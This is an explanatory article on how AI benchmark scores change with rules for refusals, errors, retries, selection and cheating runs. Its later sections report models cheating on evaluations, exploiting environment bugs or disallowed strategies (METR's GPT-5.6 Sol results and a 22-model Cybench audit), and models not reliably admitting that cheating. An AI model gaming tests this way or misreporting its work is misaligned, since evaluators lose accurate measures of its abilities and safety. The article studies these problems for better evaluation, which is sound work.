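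Bellibatlu and colleagues compared their three Claude judges on the 187 of 250 items that all three had answered under both wordings. The estimated effects of rewording changed by no more than 0.008, so the differences between the judges didn't arise because they had answered different sets of items. How the refused items would have affected the results is still unknown. Under worst-case assumptions about them, Sonnet's agreement with itself could be anywhere from 0.486 to 0.746.

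One remedy is to treat refusal as a result. Bellibatlu and colleagues propose reporting how often exactly one of the two wordings leads to a refusal, which measures an effect that the drop rule hides. Evaluators can do the same for unreadable replies. Sonnet's replies were unreadable 32.7% of the time with one set of wordings and 12.2% with the other, perhaps because some of the instructions didn't tell the judge to reply with just a single letter. Much of the apparent change in Sonnet's answers may therefore have come from the format of its replies, and Bellibatlu and colleagues don't use this result as evidence about wording.

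### When dropping answers is harmless

Dropping answers does little harm if few are missing, but the harm grows if some conditions lose more than others. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) report both situations in one experiment in *Framing the Narrative*. To test whether models adapt their political answers to the user, they placed a short biography before a survey question and asked for a rating on a five-point scale. If a model refused or gave no readable rating, they asked up to five more times and excluded the prompt if it still had no rating.

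The exclusions hardly affected the result for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. The model refused 2.4% of prompts at first, but almost no ratings were missing after the retries. Its ratings for users described as liberal and conservative differed by 0.679 points. Even if every missing rating had been as extreme as possible, the difference would have stayed between 0.676 and 0.682.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable ratings for only 59% of prompts after the retries. Refusals explain little of the shortfall, since the model refused only 5.4% of prompts on the first attempt. In most cases without a rating, it discussed the political issue at some length but never gave one. Raising its reply limit from 15 tokens to 150 in a separate test made no difference. Reporting only the refusal rate would have made this model look more cooperative than Claude Haiku 5.5, which refused 17.9% of prompts at first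 but eventually gave ratings for 88%.

Gemini's ratings were also missing more often for conservative users (47%) than for liberal ones (37%). The two groups differed by 1.06 points in the available ratings, but by only 0.90 when Macmillan-Scott and colleagues limited the comparison to cases where Gemini had answered the same question for otherwise identical users. So part of the original difference came from comparing different sets of questions and users. With so many ratings missing, the worst-case range for the difference would be about 3.4 points wide, over three times the estimate.

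Macmillan-Scott and colleagues left Gemini out of this part of the analysis, which seems right, though the exclusion narrows their conclusion. They found that every model they analysed adapted to the user's stated politics, but they analysed only models that gave a rating in most cases.

Claude Haiku 5.5 stayed in the analysis, though it is a harder case. The difference was 0.615 points in the available answers and 0.579 in matched comparisons, so the estimate looks stable. But 12% of its ratings were still missing after the retries, and the worst-case range, from −0.045 to 1.146, includes zero. Reaching the bottom of that range would require nearly every missing rating to contradict the pattern in the others, which is hard to believe. A more practical concern is that Haiku initially refused 72% of the prompts about abortion, so its average may describe its behaviour on most political topics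 fairly well but say little about its behaviour on abortion.

An evaluator can also limit missing answers in advance by setting a minimum rate of valid outputs. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) altered the internal activity of model judges to make their scores more or less biased. Stronger alterations produced fewer valid outputs, so the treatment itself caused answers to go missing, as in the rewording experiment. They accepted only alterations that kept at least 93% of outputs valid. On their scale of 1 to 10, having 7% of scores missing can leave the overall average uncertain by at most 0.63 points. That uncertainty is acceptable when looking for shifts of several points, but it could hide or create a shift of half a point.

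### Passing the question to another model

A further option is to send a refused or blocked question to a fallback model and score its answer instead. If the main model answers a share v of the questions with accuracy s, and the fallback model has accuracy f on the rest, the score is:

v·s + (1 − v)·f

Suppose a safety filter blocks 20 of 100 questions, the main model gets 64 of the other 80 right, and the fallback model gets 10 of the blocked ones right. The combined score is 74%. The main model alone would score 64% if blocked questions counted as wrong and 80% if the evaluator dropped them.

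If a company offered such a combination as a product, its customers would experience the 74% success rate, but that figure doesn't measure the main model alone. If that model could have answered 18 of the blocked questions correctly, its score without the filter would be 82%, and readers couldn't tell this from the fallback's answers. A listing that includes a score obtained with a fallback should therefore name both models and give the share of questions each one answered.

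When few prompts are blocked, the way they are scored has little effect on the result. Foster and colleagues found that content filtering caused all 47 of Claude Fable 5's failures in the second LALA run, or 2.2% of its prompts. Fable scored 62.0% with those prompts counted as zero, and would score about 63.4% if they were dropped. If a fallback model answered them and scored 56%, GPT-5.6 Sol's average over the whole run, the result would be about 63.2%, and Fable ranks first in all three cases.

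### Refusals in tests of dangerous capabilities

A refusal can reveal little about a model's ability. In the first run, Fable left six questions blank after three attempts at each. One asked for a linguistic analysis of a sentence made up mostly of invented words, and another contained a passage by Kant to which the question writer had added the word "genome". Foster and colleagues couldn't confirm that a filter was responsible, but Fable came first on the benchmark and could probably have attempted an analysis of both.

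In a literature test, scoring these blanks as zero lowers the model's score by about a point. The same rule is riskier in a test of whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, because a low score there is treated as evidence that the model is safe. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 such questions and gets 30 of the other 40 right. Counting refusals as failures gives 30%. If the developer requires extra security only for models that score above 50%, this model won't get it, even though it was right on three quarters of the questions it answered and might have known the answers to many of those it refused.

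The 30% describes what a user would get by asking each question once, using the evaluator's wording, but people who want dangerous help can reword or repeat a request. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that wording can affect whether a judge answers. In the political study, Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a rating for at least about a third of the prompts it first refused, after up to five more attempts. Those were harmless survey questions, and a model may refuse dangerous requests more consistently. But anyone who can download a model can also retrain it to stop refusing, and its original refusals then offer no protection.

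Dropping the refusals would give 75%, which isn't reliable either. A model is likely to refuse the most hazardous questions and answer those that resemble ordinary textbook material, so its accuracy on the questions it answers may not predict its accuracy on the ones it refuses. The 75% could be too high if the hazardous questions are harder, or too low if the model knows that subject especially well. Using a weaker fallback model for the refused questions would be worse still, because the score on the most hazardous questions would then come from the weaker model.

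The better approach is to measure ability and safeguards separately. To measure ability, the developer can switch off the filters and test a version of the model trained not to refuse. To measure the safeguards, it can test the public version and count how many questions the model still refuses after rewording, repetition and other attempts to get around the refusals. An outside evaluator with access only to the public version can't run the ability test, but it can still report the number of refusals and present the 30% as a minimum, since the model answered those questions correctly.

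## Missing tasks and repeated attempts in published scores

Answers can also be missing from a score because the evaluator never ran some of the tasks. Each problem in SWE-bench Verified gives a model the code of an open-source Python project and a description of a fault to repair. A grading program then checks the repair with tests that the model hasn't seen. OpenAI (2025) tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems because of trouble with its infrastructure.

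OpenAI published a score of 69.1% for o3, according to Daily AI Bites' *OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini*. If o3 had failed all 23 problems that OpenAI left out, its score on the full 500-problem test would be 69.1% × 477/500, or 65.9%. If it had solved them all, its score would be 70.5%. The 4.6-point gap between these bounds equals the share of problems left out.

The true effect is probably much smaller. OpenAI's exclusions didn't depend on anything a model wrote, so o3 couldn't gain by failing to answer hard problems. The missing problems could still be unusually hard or easy, but a similar case suggests they weren't. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a version of the test without 16 problems that don't run reliably on Epoch AI's systems, often because they need network access or incompatible software. Removing those problems would change GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard from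 59.9% to 59.8%. These figures imply that GPT-5 Mini solved about 10 of the 16, close to its rate on the rest. OpenAI's list may differ from Epoch AI's, but even if o3 had solved only half of its 23 missing problems, its score would have been about 68.2%.

OpenAI used the same 477 problems in all its runs, so its own models can be compared on equal terms. Comparisons with other companies' models are less certain. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489 problems and later models on all 500, while OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477. But when Anthropic compared its model with GPT-5 in September 2025, it used a GPT-5 score based on all 500. Anyone quoting a GPT-5 score on this benchmark therefore needs to check which set it covers.

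Missing problems matter more when models' scores are close. In September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* listed the top three models at 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%. Only four problems separated first and third place, so 23 missing problems could easily have changed the order. Vals AI has stopped testing new models on the benchmark because scores are so close to the maximum.

OpenAI has also abandoned the benchmark, partly because of faulty tests. Its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 27.6% of the problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of those, or about 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. Dropping them could change scores substantially. The best score at the time was 80.9%, and if that model had failed all 82, dropping them would raise its score to 96.8%. The exclusion would also be one-sided, because the audit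 skipped most of the problems that models passed, and some of those may have tests that accept wrong solutions.

### Errors from hosting companies

Errors outside the model can greatly lower its score, as Epoch AI found when it compared hosting companies. It ran several open models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, four times with each host. GLM-4.6 scored around 80% with two hosts and below 40% with two others, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*.

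Some hosts also rejected requests because of rate limits, especially when Epoch AI reached GLM-4.6 through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many hosts. Other hosts enforced lower token limits than they advertised, and a few responses ran past the 10-minute timeout. GLM-4.6 scored around 80% when Epoch AI reached the host Fireworks directly, but Fireworks had rate-limit errors and incomplete responses when requests went through OpenRouter.

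Epoch AI scored a question as wrong only after three failed retries. Errors alone could therefore cut a score from 80% to 40% only if half of the questions remained unanswered after all four tries. If tries failed independently, each would have to fail 84% of the time. More likely, the errors came in long bursts, or some of the cut-off responses didn't register as errors and never triggered a retry.

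Dropping the failures would bring the score back to about 80% if the failures were unrelated to the questions. That is reasonable to assume for rate limits but not for cut-off responses, which are more common when the answer is long. Epoch AI also excluded some hosts because their token limits were too low for the model. GPT-OSS 120B, for example, needed more than 32,000 tokens for this test.

Epoch AI found that hosts served GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the more established Qwen3. Counting host errors as wrong answers therefore lowers new models' scores the most, just when evaluators are under pressure to publish them.

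### What evaluation software does with failures

Evaluation software often determines what happens to a failed question before the evaluator has thought about it. LangChain's *How to retry failed runs in experiments (Python only)* describes a two-step process for LangSmith, the company's evaluation platform. The user first sets LangSmith to ignore errors, so that it doesn't log failed runs, and then compares the log with the full list of questions and reruns the missing ones. If the user skips the second step, any average calculated from the log leaves out the failures.

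The second step is easy to get wrong. The example code creates the list of successful questions under one name and uses it under another, so the program stops with an error until the user corrects the name. The method also finds only questions with no logged run. If a model returns a blank reply without causing an error, LangSmith logs the run and the question doesn't get a retry.

Mistral's guide *Retry failed records* describes a different approach, in which failed questions stay in the results with the status "error". A single command reruns them and inserts the successful results into the original run. In Mistral's example, 5 of 500 questions fail. The guide does not specify whether an average taken before the rerun covers 495 questions or all 500, which could change the score by up to one percentage point.

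Mistral also lets the user correct the task's code before rerunning the failures. The finished run can then contain 495 answers produced by one version of the code and 5 by another. If the correction changes only how the program connects to the model, this does no harm. If it changes the prompt, the 5 questions were easier or harder for the model than they would have been with the original prompt, and readers can't tell this from the final score.

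A failure in the grading code can also give the model another try. When grading fails on a question, Mistral's command reruns the whole task for that question, and Inspect does the same if the evaluator turns on retries for errors. This carries the same risk as retrying after a bug in an agent, because a model whose wrong answer crashes the grader gets another chance to answer correctly. UK AISI advises evaluators to check afterwards whether retried questions have significantly different results from the others. Evaluators can do this with Inspect because its log keeps the original errors.

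UK AISI's *inspect eval-set* lists Inspect's default settings, which are strict about most errors. Inspect repeats failed requests to the model without limit, so a rate limit normally delays a run without lowering the model's score. If any other error stops a question, the whole evaluation fails. Inspect doesn't retry single questions by default, but it restarts a failed evaluation up to 10 times if the evaluation belongs to a set. Each restart keeps the completed questions and reruns the rest, so a question can get many attempts even when single-question retries are off.

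The denominator shrinks when the evaluator relaxes these settings. With a tolerance of 10%, up to 50 of 500 questions could end in an error and go unscored, leaving worst-case bounds 10 points apart. Inspect displays a warning, but a reader who sees only the final percentage won't know that questions are missing. If an evaluation crashes, another setting can record the questions that were still running as errors and mark the evaluation as a success, which prevents endless restarts. Slow questions are the most likely to be running during a crash, so dropping them can introduce the length bias described earlier.

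| Setting | What happens to a failed question | Effect on the denominator if nobody steps in |
|---|---|---|
| LangSmith, errors ignored | The software doesn't log it | It shrinks |
| Mistral | It stays in the run as an error | Depends on how the user calculates the average |
| Inspect, default | The evaluation fails | There is no final score |
| Inspect, some errors tolerated | It stays in the log without a score | It shrinks |
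| Inspect, errors scored | Inspect grades the unfinished work | It stays the same if the grader can handle unfinished work |

In Inspect, a grader can label a blank answer as "no answer", which stays in the denominator and scores zero by default. A custom grader can also return nothing, and UK AISI explains that the question is then left out of even Inspect's count of unscored questions.

### How leaderboards treat failures

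Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models by their results on nine evaluations, retries a failed request up to 30 times. Its staff then review any question that still has no response. The company doesn't publish results affected by persistent failures. Thirty attempts are enough to overcome almost any temporary fault. Even if each attempt had a 90% chance of failing, independently of the others, only about 4% of questions would remain unanswered.

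The one exception is that a model's score may fall if every available service for that company's model blocks a question. Artificial Analysis considers the effect immaterial. This is plausible for its largest tests, but Terminal-Bench 4.0 has only 66 tasks, including some on computer security. A single blocked task could lower a model's score by up to 1.5 points on that test, or 0.15 points on the overall index, where the test has a weight of 10%.

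Individual tests have stricter rules. In GDP.pdf, models answer 100 questions about long professional documents, five times each. Artificial Analysis always divides the total score by 500 and gives zero for errors, missing attempts and attempts where the model's service can't accept the document. Each of these failures lowers a model's score by up to 0.2 points. If the grading model fails to return a verdict, however, the company doesn't accept the grading until it is complete. Errors also score zero on AutomationBench-AA, a test of office tasks that involve several programs.

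Of the 1,000 expert questions in HLE-Diamond, 272 include an image. Models that can't process images get only the text, but Artificial Analysis still grades them on all 1,000 questions. This makes sense for a ranking of general usefulness, because users with images need a model that can process them. But the resulting score is a poor measure of how well a text-only model reasons about material it can read.

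Many coding evaluations avoid missing answers by grading whatever the agent has done when it reaches a limit. In its current version of SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI allows 2 million tokens of new input and output and 20 million tokens cached from earlier steps. An agent that exceeds either limit must submit its code as it stands. Artificial Analysis does the same when an agent runs out of time on FrontierCode 2.0, a test of changes to open-source software. An agent therefore gets credit if it had already fixed the bug but was still checking its work when it reached the limit.

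For Terminal-Bench 4.0, Artificial Analysis uses the time limits and computing resources set in the benchmark's task definitions. An attempt passes only if every test passes, and it fails if the grading program runs out of time. The timeout rule is sensible when the agent's code never finishes, but harsh when the machine was slow. The company runs each task three times and averages the results, so one slow machine lowers a model's benchmark score by at most half a point.

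The official SWE-bench site has two rankings of the same 500 problems. According to SWE-bench, the full Verified leaderboard accepts anything from simple agents to systems that make several attempts and review them. The Bash Only ranking, now the default view, runs every model in the same simple agent. Bash Only is better for comparing models, because a high place in the full ranking may be due as much to the extra attempts as to the model.

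### Several attempts, one submitted answer

Developers sometimes publish scores from such multi-attempt systems alongside ordinary ones. The notes to Anthropic's announcement of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, give two main scores for SWE-bench Verified. The model solved an average of 77.2% of all 500 problems over 10 trials. With what Anthropic calls "high compute", it solved 82.0%.

Anthropic got the higher score by having the model make several attempts at each problem in parallel and discarding any that broke the project's visible regression tests, which check that existing features still work. It then used an internal scoring model to pick the best remaining attempt and ran only that one against the hidden tests. The 4.8-point gain is equivalent to 24 problems.

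The first step works like a retry rule that treats a generation as invalid if it breaks a visible test. Programmers could do the same, because they have those tests too. They couldn't reproduce the second step exactly without Anthropic's scoring model, but they could use another model as the judge. The 82.0% is therefore a fair measure of what this system delivers, although a customer who sends a single request should expect a rate closer to 77.2%.

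A score would mean something quite different if the evaluator ran the hidden tests on every attempt and kept one that passed. That is pass@k, and it requires the answer key. The two are related as follows:

score with selection = pass@k × chance of selecting a right answer when there is one

Suppose a model makes three independent attempts at each problem, each with a 60% chance of being right. At least one is right 93.6% of the time. If a selector picks a right answer in 80% of those cases, the score is 74.9%. Choosing at random gives 60%, and only a selector that always picks a right answer when there is one reaches 93.6%. By the same reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 must have produced at least one right attempt on at least 82% of the problems.

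When answers are short, the system can select the most common one without a scoring model. With access to a Python interpreter, OpenAI's o4-mini got 99.5% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition in single attempts and 100% when OpenAI took the most common of eight answers. Voting helps only if right answers are more common than any particular wrong one. In the three-attempt example, if all wrong attempts gave the same answer, the majority would be right 64.8% of the time. If each attempt instead had a 40% chance of being right, voting would lower the score to 35.2%.

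Inspect can select among several answers with or without an answer key, through settings whose names are easy to confuse. As UK AISI explains, the "best of" setting has OpenAI's service generate several answers and return the one to which the model assigned the highest probability per token. The "max" setting runs the question several times, grades every answer and keeps the highest grade, which a user without the key could not do.

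### Choosing the best configuration

An evaluator can use the answer key to choose a system, even if the system never uses it to answer a question. A developer might test ten configurations that differ in their prompts, tools or token limits, and publish the best score. Luck affects each score, so the configuration with the highest one was probably lucky. The best of several measurements therefore tends to overstate the true value, an effect called the winner's curse.

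The effect depends on how much scores vary from run to run. Suppose ten configurations are equally good and their scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a cautious figure given the results of Bjarnason and colleagues on SWE-bench Verified. The highest score will be about 2.3 points too high on average, or 2.8 points with 20 configurations. If the developer averages ten runs of each configuration, as Anthropic did for its 77.2%, the excess for the best of ten falls to about 0.7 points. It is also smaller when one configuration is clearly better than the rest, because luck has less influence on which one scores highest.

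When a configuration is chosen for its test score, part of that score comes from luck that won't carry over to new problems. Parallel attempts don't have this problem if the method of selecting an answer is fixed in advance, because the system makes a new selection for every problem and users get the same benefit on new ones.

Running the same questions more times can't remove the whole effect, because a configuration may also happen to suit those particular questions. A prompt that tells the model to look for a certain type of fault will do well on a test that contains many faults of that type. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction. After the search, the evaluator fixes a shortlist of configurations and repeatedly splits the questions in two, using one part to choose a configuration and the other to score it. In the paper's simulations and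 its experiments with MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, reporting the winner's score could overstate performance and change which system a developer would choose.

Developers don't always present their highest score as the main result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 78.2% on SWE-bench Verified when it could process up to a million tokens at once, but Anthropic led with the 77.2% from a smaller limit because the larger limit had been linked to recent technical faults. However, in the prompt for the 77.2% result, Anthropic advised the model to use its tools "ideally more than 100 times", and it doesn't report how many other prompts it tried.

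The same uncertainty affects scores from the model launches of September 2026. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compares the results that four companies published within a week for their new models on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 75.4%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 74.1%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.7% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 67.4%. Marie points out that a company may search extensively for the best configuration of its own model but take its competitors' scores from public leaderboards or announcements. If DeepSWE scores vary as much between runs as SWE-bench Verified scores do, choosing the best of ten equally good configurations could account for the 1.7-point gap between first and third.

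Each borrowed score was also produced under its original evaluator's retry rules. Marie lists these rules and the treatment of infrastructure failures among the conditions that companies only partly disclose. For Claude Opus 5 on AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% and Meta reported 50.3%. Retries alone are unlikely to explain a gap that large, and Marie suggests that the benchmark version, tools, budgets or scoring may have differed. Until the companies publish those details, the two figures can't be treated as measurements of the same thing.

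## Runs discarded for cheating, and human attempts discarded for failing

Dropping invalid generations instead of counting them as wrong can change a percentage score by no more than their share of the total, but some measures have no such limit. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, measures a model's ability as a length of time. For one OpenAI model in 2026, it estimated 11 hours under one rule for handling cheating and more than 270 hours under another.

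### The 50% time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes half of the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. Agents attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, the longest of which take a human up to 30 hours. METR marks each run (one generation by an agent) as a success or a failure and fits a curve to the results:

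P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the time horizon. METR uses the values of h and β that best fit the model's results.

If a model succeeds more than half of the time on the longest tasks, the curve reaches 50% beyond them, so the horizon is an extrapolation. On the page that lists its estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR describes those above 16 hours as unreliable with the current tasks.

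### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallows (METR, 2026). METR detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The post gives a result for each way of treating the cheating runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
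|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The second interval extends to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

The rule also changes how Sol compares with other models. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the 11.3-hour horizon puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Discarding the cheating runs would make Sol's horizon about six times Opus 4.6's 12 hours.

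METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, the company under evaluation. The conclusion may well be right, but it doesn't come from METR's own measurement.

### Why the long tasks matter so much

An invented example shows how the rule can have such a large effect. Suppose a model makes ten runs on two-hour tasks and ten on 16-hour tasks. On the two-hour tasks, it succeeds nine times and fails once, without cheating. On the 16-hour tasks, it cheats in six runs, and in the other four it succeeds twice and fails twice. With only two task lengths, the curve passes exactly through both success rates.

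| Treatment of the six cheating runs | Success rate at 16 hours | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 20% | 7.2 hours |
| Discard | 50% | 16 hours |
| Count as successes | 80% | 560 hours |

In the last row, the success rate falls so little between two-hour and 16-hour tasks that the curve doesn't reach 50% until 560 hours, which is far longer than any task the model attempted.

If the model had cheated in all ten of the 16-hour runs, discarding them would mean fitting the curve only to the shorter tasks. Suppose it had also attempted half-hour tasks. If it succeeded on 95% of those and 90% of the two-hour tasks, its horizon would be 118 hours. Raising the half-hour success rate to 97% would shorten the horizon to 22 hours, because the curve would fall more steeply.

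The same effect appears in METR's real data. In a March post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, and the model's estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

Discarding Sol's cheating runs left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain the very wide interval. METR's post doesn't give the share of runs that involved cheating, overall or by task length, but the loss of whole tasks suggests that Sol cheated far more on some tasks than on others. METR normally makes six runs per task. If Sol had cheated at random in 30% of its runs, the chance of it cheating in all six runs of a given task would have been less than 0.1%, and METR would probably not have lost any of the suite's 228 tasks.

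In cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs, according to The Decoder. If that share of runs were invalid, an ordinary success rate could change by at most 12.6 points, depending on how those runs were counted. METR's tasks are different, and Sol may have cheated more often on them, but even a modest share of cheating runs can change a time horizon many times over if those runs are on the long tasks.

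### An audit of 22 models on cyber tasks

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) reports enough counts to compare the rules with one another and with the same models' results after a warning not to cheat. The study gave 22 models 23 medium-difficulty tasks from Cybench, a security benchmark in which an agent must find a hidden string by exploiting a weakness in a practice system. Each model tried each task once under each of three prompts. An AI judge and a pattern-matching program searched every record for cheating, and a human reviewer settled the remaining disagreements.

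When given no instruction about cheating, the models passed 210 of 506 runs (41.5%). They cheated in 78 of those passes (37.1%). Under the count-as-wrong rule, only the other 132 passes count, so the score is 26.1%. Every model cheated at least once except DeepSeek R1, which passed no tasks.

The models also tried to cheat in 89 runs that failed. Dropping all 167 runs with cheating gives a success rate of 38.9% (132 out of 339). Dropping only the 78 that passed gives 30.8%, a one-sided exclusion like the one in SOCRATES.

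The table shows these results for all the models and for two models that passed the same number of tasks. The last two rows come from separate runs with an instruction not to cheat. Any cheating in those runs counts as a failure.

| Rule | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count cheated passes as successes | 19 of 23, 83% | 19 of 23, 83% | 210 of 506, 41.5% |
| Count cheating as failure | 8 of 23, 35% | 15 of 23, 65% | 132 of 506, 26.1% |
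| Drop every run with cheating | 8 of 8, 100% | 15 of 18, 83% | 132 of 339, 38.9% |
| Drop only cheated passes | 8 of 12, 67% | 15 of 19, 79% | 132 of 428, 30.8% |
| Tell the model not to cheat | 20 of 23, 87% | 17 of 23, 74% | 174 of 483, 36.0% |
| Threaten automatic failure | 14 of 23, 61% | 16 of 23, 70% | 174 of 506, 34.4% |

The two models tie if passes obtained by cheating count as successes. GPT-5.5 leads by 30 points if those passes count as failures, and Opus 4.8 leads by 17 points if the evaluator excludes every run that involved cheating. Opus 4.8's score is then perfect, but it covers only the eight tasks on which the model didn't cheat.

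Clean passes rose from 132 to 174 when the instructions included a threat of automatic failure, which gives some idea of what the models could have done honestly. Kouremetis and colleagues found that 18.9% of pass-or-fail results changed between prompts when the model hadn't cheated under either. If those changes were random, the number of clean passes over 506 runs would typically shift by about 10, so an increase of 42 is too large to put down to chance.

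Even with the threat, the models cheated in 43 runs. The honest success rate under that prompt is therefore between 34.4%, if none of those runs could have succeeded honestly, and 42.9%, if all of them could. For the original runs, dropping the cheating runs gives 38.9%, which is within this range, while counting them as wrong gives 26.1%, which is well below it. Dropping them therefore worked reasonably well on average, despite its absurd result for Opus 4.8.

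The comparison assumes that the threat affected only cheating, which may not be true. Opus 4.8 never cheated under the threat, yet it solved six fewer tasks than under the milder instruction. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that two runs of the same model can differ by about four tasks by chance. A difference of six is slightly larger than that, but it is not surprising to see one among 22 models.

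In the audit, Grok 4.20 ended most of its 23 runs under the milder instruction almost immediately, and Kouremetis and colleagues left out all 23. This exclusion raised the average clean-pass rate under that instruction to 36.0%, compared with 34.4% under the threat, although each instruction produced 174 clean passes. If the excluded runs counted as failures, both averages would be 34.4%.

The audit defines cheating broadly enough to include failed attempts to cheat, so some of the 78 cheated passes may contain an honest solution. The original prompt also had no rule against cheating, and a model can reasonably use a tool that nobody has restricted. An earlier audit with a narrower definition found cheating in only 3.4% of successful Cybench runs.

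### What a cheating run shows about ability

A run in which the model cheats doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly. METR's standard rule counts such a run as a failure. A good argument for this is that the model had a chance to solve the task and delivered something else, so a user who needed the work done would not have got it. The rule also means that a model gains nothing by cheating, just as it gains nothing by abstaining.

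Counting cheating as failure, however, mixes ability with conduct. Two equally skilled models get different horizons if one cheats more often, and training a model to cheat less could lengthen its horizon without changing what it can do. In tests of dangerous capabilities, counting cheating as failure can make a model look safer than it is, as with refusals. The audit suggests that models often cheat on tasks they could have solved honestly. If the threat's only effect was to stop cheating, the models could have honestly solved between a quarter and a half of the tasks they cheated on.

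Counting cheating as success is the hardest rule to defend when measuring software skill, because a model can find a flaw in a test environment without being able to do a 16-hour programming job. Finding the flaw still takes some ability, which may itself be worrying in a security evaluation.

Sol's honest horizon could fall outside METR's two figures, 11.3 and 270 hours, because extra successes on short tasks can shorten a horizon. If Sol cheated on some short tasks that it could have solved, its honest horizon might be below 11.3 hours. But most of the difference between the figures must come from long tasks, where counting cheating runs as failures can only lower the estimate. The 11.3-hour figure is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, assuming METR caught nearly all the cheating.

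That assumption matters under every rule, because undetected cheating counts as success. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* treats its detected cheating rates as lower bounds. AISI staff manually review the records behind every capability result they publish. Asking the models can't replace this review, since they didn't reliably admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

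In one case, AISI had misconfigured a task so that no honest solution existed, and the model persistently tried to cheat. Those runs can't show whether the model could have solved a working version. Evaluators should either drop a broken task for every model or repair it and run it again.

Repair also works for tasks with a loophole. For the current task set it announced in January 2026, METR (2026) updated 53 tasks and removed 15, partly because some were easy to exploit. Running Sol again on repaired versions of the long tasks would give evidence that the original runs can't provide under any rule. Anthropic did something similar on BrowseComp when it blocked the leaked material and asked the questions again.

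### Which human attempts set the task lengths

The horizon also depends on t, the human time for each task, and METR discards some human attempts when estimating it. Kwa and colleagues hired skilled professionals to try the tasks and discarded every attempt that failed or broke the rules, for example by using forbidden AI tools. They then took the geometric mean of the remaining times, which a few very slow attempts raise less than they would an ordinary average. In the two collections that contain the longer tasks, 286 attempts succeeded. The paper gives the total as 558 in one place and 454 in another, so they discarded between 37% and 49% of the attempts.

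A few research tasks have a fixed length of eight hours, and the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. For other tasks, where nobody succeeded or nobody tried, METR relies on researchers' time estimates. This is common among the long tasks. METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in the current set that take eight hours or more.

METR therefore applies the drop rule to people and the count-as-wrong rule to models. Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for discarding human failures. Measuring how human success rises with time would take many more attempts, and people often failed for reasons that don't apply to a model, such as boredom or a lack of expertise in the subject. The payment scheme made this worse, because people could earn more by guessing quickly or giving up early and moving to another task.

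Discarding failed human attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose five people would need 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours to finish a task, but each stops after eight hours. Three succeed, and the geometric mean of their times is four hours. The geometric mean for all five would be eight. If every task's length were underestimated by half, every model's horizon would be too.

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this bias and expect it to be largest for long tasks, where the human success rate is often below 50%. They note that it could also make progress look slower than it is, because the longer tasks determine newer models' horizons.

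Survival analysis, a method from medical statistics, could use some of the discarded attempts by treating a failure after six hours, for example, as evidence that the task takes that person more than six hours. In another January post, on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) accepts that this would raise the estimated task lengths but defends leaving the failures out, because people so often failed for irrelevant reasons. Standard survival analysis also assumes that people who stop at a given point would have needed about as much more time as those who carry on. People often stop because they are stuck, so the corrected lengths could still be too short.

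*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for comparing models with how often humans succeed at each length of task instead of with a fixed 50% success rate. The difference could be large, since Kwa and colleagues got a horizon of only about 1.5 hours when they applied the 50% measure to their human participants, although they paid people for up to eight hours per task. They think the payment scheme made this figure artificially low. That is a fair reason to distrust it, but it also means that nobody yet has a good human success rate to compare with a model's.

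Other errors make the tasks look too long. METR's March post estimates that 80% of single human times are within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. With so much noise, the tasks listed as longest will tend to be those whose lengths METR has overestimated. Correcting for this might cut the horizons of the best models by about 30%, though METR can't rule out a cut of anywhere from zero to 60%. The participants also knew less about each task than someone who does similar work every day, which made them slower. METR has not yet modelled the human failures, so it is unclear whether its task lengths are too short or too long overall.

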